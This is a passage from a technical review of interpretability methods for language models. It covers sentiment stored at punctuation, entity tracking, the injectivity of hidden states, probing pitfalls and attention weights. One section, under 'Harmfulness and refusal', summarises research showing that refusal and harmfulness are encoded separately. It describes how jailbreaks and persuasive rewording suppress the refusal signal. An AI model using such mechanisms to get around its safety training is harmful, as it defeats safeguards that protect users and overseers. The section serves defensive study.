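Removing sentiment at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half of the 38 points lost when it was removed everywhere. This is a large share for so few tokens, especially as the researchers did not choose reviews whose commas came right after an expression of opinion. Replacing the whole state at the commas lowered accuracy by only one more point, so for this task the sentiment direction seems to account for nearly everything useful there. Unlike the emotion readings at "throwing", these results show that the model uses the information stored at the tokens being studied.

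The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), compares the punctuation with the words before it. In its test stories, one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model must predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. The researchers patched in value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Patching only the phrases before the punctuation reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and patching everything reduced it by 75%.

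Punctuation mattered more, relative to the phrases, when the question was further away. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences after each statement of preference and divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with no extra text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. A summary may be easier to find from a distance than the original words, but four distances in one kind of story are limited evidence for a general claim.

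After the punctuation, the information passes through other positions. In these stories, attention heads that focused mainly on the comma after the relevant preference wrote to the next mention of the character's name and to the word "feels". Later heads read from those two positions to produce the answer. Information can also reach the last token directly. When GPT-2 completed a short film review, some heads at the last token attended to the adjective and verb that expressed the opinion, while others read a summary from the second occurrence of "movie".

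### How general is the effect?

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested punctuation more severely, on logic instead of sentiment. They fine-tuned small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In one layer at a time, they set the states at full stops and question marks to zero, and the punctuation was necessary in that layer if accuracy collapsed. They also set everything except the punctuation to zero, to see whether accuracy stayed high, which would mean the punctuation was sufficient.

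Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. It was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers, but not both necessary and sufficient in any of them.

Even the GPT-2 result is weaker support for clause summaries than it first appears. The five layers are the last five, and in those layers the question mark alone was sufficient. The question mark ends the prompt, so if the model gives its answer from that position, the answer has to be there by the final layer, whatever happened at the earlier full stops. In the first five layers, the full stops by themselves were necessary but not sufficient.

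Setting states to zero also puts the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which can have odd effects. When Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark in one of GPT-2's early layers, accuracy was high. It fell as they restored more of the other tokens while leaving the full stops at zero, even though the restored tokens added information.

A less disruptive experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took one prompt beginning "Dave is nice." and another beginning "Ben is purple.", and replaced the state at the first full stop of the Dave prompt with the one from the Ben prompt. They then asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek answered as if the prompt had contained the sentence about Ben in about 60% of cases when the swap was at layer 4, and in about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. Swapping the states of the sentence itself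 worked well in the earliest layers but much less well by layer 4, as expected if the sentence's content moves to its full stop over the first few layers. Gemma again showed almost no effect.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how much text each model can process, or from Gemma having been trained to imitate another model. One model of each kind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The task may matter too, since Tigges and colleagues report replicating their sentiment findings in Gemma and other models.

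In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a single token's hidden states contain. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct that text from one token's states, and scored the token by the reconstruction error. Determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation gave the lowest errors in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, while nouns gave some of the highest. This may be because a noun's states have to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for the preceding text.

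This makes context readable at punctuation but does not show that the models use it there. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested its importance by deleting such tokens from the input. Removing punctuation lowered the accuracy of four models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, and removing common function words lowered it by 3.0 to 6.5 points. Accuracy also fell when GPT-4o deleted only the tokens that it considered unnecessary for the meaning. But besides removing whatever the model stores at a comma, deleting the comma makes the sentence harder to parse and less like the model's training text. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that the models use summaries stored at these tokens.

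In Claude's marriage pair, the late-layer difference peaked at "throwing", not at the full stop after "lately". This is only one prompt and one emotion, and later tokens may not use the position with the largest reading. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that the contrast will be at the punctuation.

### Gathering or retrieval

A model may combine the information in each clause as it processes the text and store the result where later positions can use it. A change in meaning should then be readable soon after the differing token. Alternatively, the model may leave the separate pieces of information at their original positions until they are retrieved for a later token, in which case little of the change should be readable before the question appears.

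Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with a task that seems to require gathering information from several sentences. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes changes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Put the watch into Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue. A person might update a mental list after each sentence.

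The researchers trained probes on the states at the final "the" in CodeLlama-13B. One set was trained to predict which box each object was in, across all seven boxes. Its accuracy stayed below 0.3 for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. A third set could identify which objects the text had mentioned. The final state therefore contained the contents of the queried box and some record of the other objects, but no usable list of which object was in which box.

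Tang and colleagues also probed the phrases that describe each change, and could not read the updated contents of the affected box there. This suggests that the model had not built the full list earlier and dropped it once the question named a box. At the last token, the box's earlier contents were not readable in lower layers than its final contents, as they should have been if the model had applied the changes in sequence there. The model therefore seems to combine the relevant changes in parallel.

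The model does combine some information along the way. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", information about the removal reaches "jar" and the box number, and a probe could read it at both within the first ten or so layers. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar among the box's contents again, but erasing it at the box number didn't affect whether the model listed the jar. The model therefore appears to use this information only at "jar", where it seems to record that the jar was removed but not which box it was removed from.

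Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes that the standard test would not reveal. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but a general mark on "hat" would remove it. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the mark in the best single layer corrected the mistake.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B errors | Llama-3.1-70B errors | Repaired (13B, 70B) |
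|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24%, 50% |

The predictions held well for the smaller model. The larger one almost never failed when an object returned, so it must somehow use the order of events.

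A model probably gathers sentiment but not the contents of boxes because sentiment helps to predict the next words of almost any review and fits on a single scale. A complete list of seven boxes takes much more room and is of little use until someone asks about one of them. Tang and colleagues mention a similar idea from other research, that pretraining does little to make models learn information irrelevant to the task at hand. The order of the text doesn't explain the difference, because the question comes at the end in both tasks.

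A single model can show both patterns. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the last word in rules such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", so that "happy" became "great". GPT-2 used the replacement word in about 50% of cases when the state was replaced in the first layer, but in only about 5% by layer 6. After that, later positions no longer depended on the state at that word. With rules such as "All blue things are nice", the same kind of replacement worked in at least about 40% of cases at every layer, in all three models. The model seems to move information from the "if" rule to later positions in early layers, but to keep reading the "all" rule from its original position.

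### Harmfulness and refusal

The content of a contrast can also change between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Chat models receive each message inside a template, which adds special tokens after the message to mark where the reply begins. In the Tylenol prompt, the word "Assistant" and its colon mark that point. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

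Both tokens can attend to the whole instruction, but the models refused harmful requests less often when the prompt stopped at the end of the instruction. Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of harmful requests with the full template and 58.9% without the tokens after the instruction. Removing those tokens lowered the rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

Harmful requests usually lead to refusals, which makes the two hard to separate in hidden states. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored a new state h by

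s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

where cos is cosine similarity, so a positive score places the request nearer to the refused harmful ones. Harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly scored positive at the last token of the instruction and negative at the last token of the template. Harmless requests that it had refused did the opposite. The states thus group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the coming refusal at the end of the template.

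The difference between the two averages at each position gives a direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either to harmless requests made the models refuse more of them. To separate the two, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request made Qwen2 switch from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model judges the request.

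This experiment doesn't establish the claim about position, because the researchers added the directions at all the instruction's tokens. The evidence for separate positions comes from the grouping of the states, which is correlational, and from the shortened template, which also makes the prompt unlike those from training. In a different model, Sofroniew and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.11 between the end of the user's message and the colon, which also suggests separate positions.

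The separation would explain how some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) succeed. Zhao and colleagues found cases where the refusal score at the end of the template turned negative while the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction remained high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too, and then the model no longer seemed to represent the request as harmful at either position.

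## Measuring and probing the contrast at each position

The simplest way to look for the contrast at a later position is to measure its length, ‖Δ(l,t)‖. In the Tylenol pair, the length is above zero at "mg", at "Tylenol" and at the colon after "Assistant". But a nonzero length at a later position is unsurprising, because the length would also be above zero at the colon if the two prompts differed only in something trivial, such as "really great" instead of "really good".

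### Why different prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a causal transformer almost surely maps any two different prompts to different final-layer states at the last token. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to these states is almost surely injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

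Here s and s′ are the prompts and r is the last-token state. Matrix products, softmax, layer normalisation and the usual activation functions are all real-analytic, so a power series describes them exactly near any point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first differing token. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same last-token state. Training keeps that probability at zero, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

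The theorem about the last token also covers the shared suffix, because under the causal mask the state at "Tylenol" is the same as the last state of a prompt that stops at "Tylenol". *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately. In any given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same state whatever the weights, or almost all weights give every pair different states. Layer 0 is an example of the first case, because "000" has the same embedding after a 1 as after an 8.

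Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about five billion pairs of last-token states, and found no two identical. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest, appended each vocabulary token in turn, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were mostly code snippets that differed only in trailing blank lines.

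Another of their tests resembles a minimal pair with a shared suffix. They put 10,000 random Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". Both models predicted "dog" every time, even though the earlier text affected the final-layer state at "lazy". The two closest states were 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B.

The distinction may still have had a tiny effect on the probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends from hidden states to output distributions, so that almost any change in the prompt changes the probabilities at least slightly. A claim that a distinction affects the output therefore also needs to specify a minimum effect size.

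### Recovering the text with SIPIT

If no two prompts share a state, the states identify the text. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers the text from the hidden states at every position in one layer. At position 1, it tries one token after another until the model produces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials.

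In practice, SIPIT tries far fewer tokens because it uses gradients to choose which to try first. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it tried less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per position on average. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

SIPIT needs the hidden states at all positions. The last state alone also determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between having a single correct answer and being able to compute it efficiently. SIPIT reruns the model for every guess, which neither a simple probe nor the model's next layer can do. A hidden state can therefore determine the whole prompt even when a probe cannot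 extract most facts about the prompt from it.

### When states come arbitrarily close

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to contradict injectivity. They compare a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of the position encoding fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as n grows, which they call representational collapse. This happens because attention scores are bounded, so no single token can keep a large share of the weight as n grows, and one extra copy changes the final state less and less.

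Both theorems can hold because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. With equal attention, as in the earlier four-token example, one layer turns the digit's contrast of 9 into 9/t at a later position t, which is 2.25 at position 4, 0.09 at position 100 and 0.0009 at position 10,000. Injectivity guarantees a distance above zero for each pair of prompts up to some maximum length, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance that holds for all lengths.

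Rounding can then remove the remaining difference. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the state at position 10,000 is around 13 in both runs, a difference of 0.0009 will disappear about 99 times in 100. A trained model can avoid much of this dilution by concentrating its attention on the digit. The Tylenol prompt is also short, so it dilutes the difference less.

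Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string of ones, with and without an extra one at the end. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of the number format's precision. The states converged more slowly for strings of varied digits. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Gemini 1.5 made the kind of mistakes that collapse would produce. When asked for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Barbero and colleagues report only Gemini's answers, not its hidden states, so the link to collapse in Gemini is an inference.

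These experiments used long runs of one digit, so they do not conflict with the billions of comparisons by Nikolaou and colleagues, who used ordinary text and code. The number format also affects whether states are identical. Von Strauss found no identical states in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit states, but found a modest number, mainly in deeper layers, after rounding the states to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights in 4 bits, which leaves the states in a finer format. A contrast of exactly zero at a position in the shared suffix may therefore result from rounding, so it is worth repeating the run at higher precision before concluding that the difference did not reach that position.

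### How large is a large distance?

Raw distances are difficult to compare across layers and models. Nikolaou and colleagues report these minimum distances between the last-token states of different prompts:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

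The distances grow several hundredfold with depth. Von Strauss, who also found growth with depth in LLaMA-3 and Qwen, attributes it to the hidden states getting longer. The separation was roughly stable across layers when divided by a typical hidden-state length for each layer. A map of raw ‖Δ(l,t)‖ can therefore make a distinction seem to form in the late layers when only the scale has changed.

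Dividing by ‖h_A(l,t)‖ corrects for scale, but it doesn't show whether the contrast is large for a change of one token. That requires a comparison with unrelated one-token changes:

R(l,t) = ‖Δ(l,t)‖ / median of ‖Δ_k(l,t)‖ over k

Here Δ_k is the contrast that the kth unrelated change produces at the same layer and position. Suppose changing the dose produces a contrast of 12 at the colon, and five unrelated changes produce contrasts of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9. The median of those five is 4, so R is 12/4 = 3.

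The ratio depends heavily on which changes the researcher makes. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested three kinds of change to mathematics questions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model: swapping one digit for another, replacing the digit with a random word, and adding random noise to the digit's embedding. The table gives the average distance between the altered embeddings, and the strength of the change at the last prompt token relative to the variation between questions along the same directions.

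| Change | Distance at the input | Signal relative to variation between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Another digit | 0.70 | 0.0009–0.0037 |
| A random word | 1.42 | 0.011–0.205 |
| Random noise | 1.46 | 0.0001–0.0010 |

The word change and the noise start out the same size, but the word change has a much larger effect at the end of the prompt. Noise is therefore a poor baseline, because almost any real change of token would look important by comparison. Random words are also a poor baseline for a change of digit, since their effect is large enough to make almost any such change look unimportant.

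For the Tylenol pair, a fairer comparison would add the same irrelevant sentence, such as "I came home on bus 1", to both prompts, and then change the bus number to 8 while keeping the dose at 1000mg. This also swaps a 1 for an 8 in nearly the same text, but doesn't change the danger.

A large R may show that the model responds strongly to a change, but the meaning of the contrast depends on its direction, which even a well-chosen ratio doesn't measure. Shalev Merin made a similar comparison in Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, by varying one token in a question and dividing the resulting spread of the last-token states by the spread between different questions. The ratio was 5–7% for a number that the answer depended on, 3–6% for a number in an irrelevant sentence and 4–6% for a colour word in that sentence, so irrelevant details changed the states almost as much as relevant ones.

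### Training a probe at every layer and position

A probe can test for a distinction, such as whether a dose is dangerous. The researcher needs many pairs in which no single token predicts the label. For example, adding 800mg and 10000mg to the two Tylenol doses gives a safe dose that starts with 8 and a dangerous one that starts with 1. Including other drugs and kinds of danger makes the test stronger.

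The next step is to run the model, save h(l,t) from every layer at matching places (the last digit, the unit, the drug, the full stop and the colon), and train a separate classifier for each combination of layer and place. Shalev Merin's standard probe first puts the entries of the state on the same scale. It then keeps the 256 directions in which the training states vary most and fits a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a softmax.

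How the researcher splits the data affects the result as much as the choice of classifier. With a random split, the test set will contain near copies of training prompts, and a probe can succeed by memorizing the wording. All prompts from one template should go into the same part of the data, so that the probe is tested on new sentences. The same applies to words, so if "Tylenol" and "ibuprofen" appear in training, the test set should use other drugs. The two inputs of a pair also have to stay together, for the reason given in the discussion of the prefix.

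When a researcher trains many probes, the best one can score well above chance by luck. Probing ten token positions in each of 32 layers takes 320 probes. On 100 balanced test items, a useless probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the best of 320 independent useless probes would score about 64%. Probes in neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but the researcher should still choose the best layer and position on one set of prompts and report its accuracy on another.

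Two comparisons help interpret the scores. One is with accuracy on the shared prefix, the negative control described earlier, which must be 50%. The other is with a classifier trained only on the input embeddings of the tokens that vary, up to and including position t. If this classifier reaches 90% accuracy and the probe on hidden states reaches 92%, the probe has found little that the words themselves don't provide.

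### What a linear probe can combine by itself

The embedding baseline matters because a linear probe can itself perform some of the computation that a researcher might attribute to the model. The feed-forward unit in the earlier example detected an overdose by adding three entries, for the number, the unit and the drug. A linear probe can add the same entries and check whether the total exceeds 2.5. It would then detect the overdose at the colon even if the model had only copied the three facts there without combining them.

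To show that the model has combined its inputs, the researcher needs a label that no weighted sum can produce. Danger in water is an example:

| | The water is 1m deep | The water is 8m deep |
|---|---|---|
| An adult dives in head first | Dangerous | Fairly safe |
| An adult who can't swim falls in | Fairly safe | Dangerous |

A linear classifier that receives only copies of the depth and the action can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Shalev Merin calls this limit the copy ceiling, meaning the accuracy of the same probe when it is given only a record of which input tokens were present. If a probe on the hidden states clearly exceeds this ceiling on new prompts, that is evidence that the model has combined the inputs.

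Reading the danger with a probe isn't yet evidence that the model has worked it out. A network can mix two inputs so richly that probes can read almost any function of them. Shalev Merin found this in Qwen2.5-7B just before the model wrote the result of adding or subtracting two digits. Probes could read the correct result there, but they could also read four random functions of the same digits, with accuracies of 0.99–1.00.

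Changing the operation is one way to separate these cases. When "gave her 13 stickers" becomes "took 13 of her stickers", a computed result should change from the sum to the difference, while a generic mixture should favour the same combinations as before. Shalev Merin's first version of this test compared probe accuracies and failed on a case with a known answer, because every accuracy was close to 1. A second version, which compared how much of the variation in the states each combination explained, passed in two model families. But in small models trained from scratch, it also gave a positive result at positions where the value was readable but unused, so a positive result does not show that the model uses the value.

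### When the probe recognises the word

Probe accuracy is easiest to misread at the token that differs. A probe trained on "This week has been hard" and "This week has been good" will separate "hard" from "good" perfectly at layer 0, before the model has processed any context. A perfect score at layer 20 may therefore reflect only the word's identity, which the residual stream carries forward from layer 0.

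If a probe trained on "hard", "awful", "good" and "lovely" also succeeds on "bleak" and "splendid", it has not just memorised a list of words. But the new words' embeddings may still have something in common with the old ones, because "bleak" is unfavourable in most contexts. The researcher should therefore compare the probe's scores on the new words at later layers with its score on them at layer 0. An improvement is better evidence that the model has added something from the context.

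A stricter test uses one word whose meaning is determined by earlier text. In "The zookeeper checked the seal" and "The plumber checked the seal", the token "seal" has the same embedding in both sentences, so a probe at that position must score 50% at layer 0. Any success at later layers depends on information that attention has brought in. The clue has to come before the word because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

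But the differing token is now "zookeeper" or "plumber", and the probe could be detecting a copy of the job title at "seal". The test sentences should use different clues from the training sentences, such as an aquarium and a leaking pipe. If the probe still separates the animal from the stopper, it has detected something that the different clues have in common. This might be the sense of the word or the general topic of the sentence. Adding sentences about the zoo's plumbing would help distinguish the two.

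A researcher can also learn a direction at one position and test it at another. A direction that separates "hard" from "good" might also separate the two versions of the later sentence about a party. Every token in that sentence is the same in both versions, so the separation can't come from the token at the test position. But an attention head can copy the code for "hard" or "good" forward, and the same direction would detect the copy. Directions learned from entirely different material, such as the story-based emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues used, avoid much of this problem.

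A probe's failure to transfer to a new position is also hard to interpret. The average state at a verb differs from the average state at a colon, and this difference alone can put every example on one side of the probe's boundary. Subtracting each position's average, calculated from the training prompts, corrects for this. If the direction still fails, the model may lack the distinction at the new position or may represent it differently there.

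A probe can also be powerful enough to learn almost any labelling, so Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 94% on the random ones, its selectivity is 3 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the model. High selectivity doesn't rule out copying, because a small probe can read a copied word without memorising anything.

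### A digit that is present but hard to read

All of these precautions guard against a probe that succeeds too easily. Shalev Merin's November 2026 preprint shows that a probe can also fail to read information that is certainly there. The study is by a single independent researcher, who fixed the predictions and decision rules for most of the experiments in advance.

The study used two looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, and two ordinary ones, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four give every digit its own token. Shalev Merin made 137 families of questions from 77 school mathematics questions. Each family had ten copies of a question that differed only in the last digit of one number. The probe had to predict that digit from the state at the last prompt token, and chance accuracy was 0.10.

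A standard probe receives one state at a time. The minimal-pair probe is the same classifier, but it receives each state after subtraction of the average over its family of ten. For a family of only two prompts, A and B, the subtraction gives

h_B − (h_A + h_B)/2 = Δ/2

and −Δ/2 for prompt A. The minimal-pair probe therefore reads the contrast directly, without everything that the prompts have in common.

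| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe, 5,249 training questions | Best single-prompt probe, 45,249 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

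The score of 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In the other layers tested, the best probe reached only 0.29, even with 45,249 questions. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes.

The minimal-pair result shows more than a nonzero distance between activations. The probe worked on questions it had never seen, so each digit must affect the activations similarly across questions. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe trained on numbers needed to answer the question could also identify a number in an irrelevant sentence, with an accuracy of 0.78–0.97. We would expect this if attention heads write roughly the same vector for a digit wherever it appears.

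The standard probe fails because the mark the digit leaves is small compared with the differences between questions. Suppose that, along the relevant direction, an 8 puts the state 1 unit higher than a 1 does, while the states for different questions vary with a standard deviation of 10. The best possible guess at the digit from a single state along that direction is then right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Subtracting the family average removes the variation between questions and leaves the digit's effect. The standard probe works when the questions hardly vary. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", it decoded both numbers with an accuracy of 0.96–1.00.

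The probe still works fairly well with only one matching prompt. It scored 0.65–0.90 across the four models when Shalev Merin subtracted a single other version of the question, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the average of ten.

The minimal-pair probe still cannot decode a new prompt from that prompt alone, because it needs at least one other version of the same question. Its result falls between "present" and "readable" as this report uses the words. Later layers also receive only one prompt at a time, so a signal that appears only after subtraction may be of little use to them, although they can combine information in ways that a probe cannot.

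In Ouro-2.6B, the average of 0.79 fell just short of the 0.80 that Shalev Merin had set in advance for a successful replication. The family experiment in Ouro-1.4B was exploratory. The single-prompt probes were still improving slightly with more training questions on one of the two test sets, so a much larger dataset might narrow the gap. All the main experiments used arithmetic questions, and nobody has yet shown how large the gap is for meanings such as danger.

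### What success and failure show

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. A 2026 study by Kudo and colleagues used a standard probe to test whether a model works out an intermediate result before it starts to write its reasoning, and counted a value as available only if the probe reached 90% accuracy. When Shalev Merin repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of probe decoded one of the question's original digits with only 59% accuracy at the last prompt token. The 90% rule would count that digit as unavailable there, but the minimal-pair probe decoded it perfectly.

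A successful probe is equally weak evidence that the model has computed something. Every token that Shalev Merin varied could be decoded at the end of the prompt. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe decoded the irrelevant number with an accuracy of 0.96–1.00 and the colour word with 0.99–1.00, though changing the number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of families. If a position holds copies of all the inputs, a probe for a result may be calculating the result from them. In the Tylenol pair, a probe that distinguishes 1000mg from 8000mg at the colon could be reading a copy of the digit, even though the colon is the same in both prompts.

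A model can also compute a value that a probe reads easily at a position where the model doesn't use it. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, the model has to identify the country, which the text never names. The cities came from 25 countries, so chance accuracy was 0.04, and a readout of the country from the embeddings of the cities' names reached only 0.38.

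From layer 12 on, a simple classifier identified the country at the last prompt token with an accuracy of 0.92–1.00. It was about as accurate at the last token of the city's name, with 0.94–0.96 from layer 8 on. Replacing the states, however, had very different effects at the two positions. When Shalev Merin replaced the state at the city's name in layers 4 to 12 with the state from a city in another country, the answer changed to that country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. The same replacement at the last prompt token changed at most 5% of the answers in any layer tested up to layer 20.

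The country information at the last token could be a by-product, or later layers could retrieve the needed information from the city's position again, overriding the replacement. In either case, being able to read the country almost perfectly at the last token did not show where the model was using it.

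## What attention weights show

A probe can find information at a position without showing how it got there. Attention weights show how strongly each head draws on every earlier position, but a weight of 0.4 from the colon after "Assistant" to the digit in the Tylenol pair does not by itself show that the colon got the dose from the digit.

### Comparing two attention maps

A head's attention map is a table of its weights α(t,j), with a row for each position t and a column for each position j that it can attend to. For a minimal pair, the researcher runs both prompts and records the weight that every later position gives to the differing token, in every layer and head, along with the change:

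Δα(t,d) = α_B(t,d) − α_A(t,d)

The rows before the digit must be identical in the two maps, which provides the same negative control as for probes.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a suffix of 25 tokens gives 25,600 weights on the digit for each prompt. Some of these may change a lot for reasons unrelated to danger. As with probes, the researcher should check the selected heads on new pairs and use a harmless edit, such as changing the bus number, as a baseline. In their negation study, Yoon and colleagues ranked heads by the overall size of the change in attention from the last prompt token. They then restored the original outputs of selected heads in new prompts, which moved the model's preference more than restoring those of matched random heads did.

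An attention weight of zero on the digit would rule out direct transfer from it in that head and layer. Softmax gives every visible position a weight above zero, but a tiny weight still limits what the head can transfer. For example, if the weight is 0.001 and the digit's value vector has a length of 20 after the head maps it back to full width, the digit adds a vector of length 0.02. The information may still arrive through another head, another layer or a position in between.

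A high attention weight shows that information can pass from one position to another, but not what that information is. The value vector at the digit may carry the digit's identity, its position, the fact that it is a number, or something about the opening of the message.

### First tokens and punctuation

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads place most of their attention on a position that contributes little, usually the first token. Researchers call this position an attention sink. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that, on web text, the first position took 40% of all attention in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, 49% in Qwen-3-14B and 65% in two Llama models.

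Suppose the digit's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1 between the two prompts, while the first token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The digit's share of the attention not on the first token then falls from 60% to 33%. Both the weight and the share are useful, because the share alone doesn't show that the head has partly switched off.

However, attention to the first token sometimes carries information. Adler and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 that attend to this token and copy information about its position.

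Punctuation and line breaks also draw attention whatever the text is about. Adler and colleagues found that in Llama models, these boundary tokens receive 1.4–1.7 times more attention per occurrence than content tokens. Different positions attend to them than to the first token, so they are not simply substitutes for it as attention sinks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces much of this attention in one layer to a single component of the key weights, which affects how most of the layer's heads attend to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks.

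Much of the attention to distant punctuation seems to transfer nothing useful. In Mistral-7B, commas, articles and line breaks at least 65 tokens back receive about a sixth of the attention that does not go to sinks. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), they carry "nothing the query reads". But Tigges and colleagues found that removing sentiment information at commas lowered a model's accuracy, so a comma can also hold information that the model uses, and the attention weight alone doesn't show whether it does.

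A baseline helps show when a weight is unusual. Adler and colleagues average the attention that one type of token gives to another over a large body of text, then rescale these averages to sum to one over the tokens in a particular prompt. If the weight from the colon to a full stop is normally 0.15, a weight of 0.16 in the Tylenol prompt is close to normal and need not have anything to do with overdoses.

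### When the value vector matters more

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) showed this in BERT, a model without a causal mask. Earlier studies had found that BERT gave very high weights to the special token that separates two passages, but that changing those weights barely affected its predictions.

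Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplied. The rank correlation was −0.69 for the separator, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. It was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for other tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their average weights were similar. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight.

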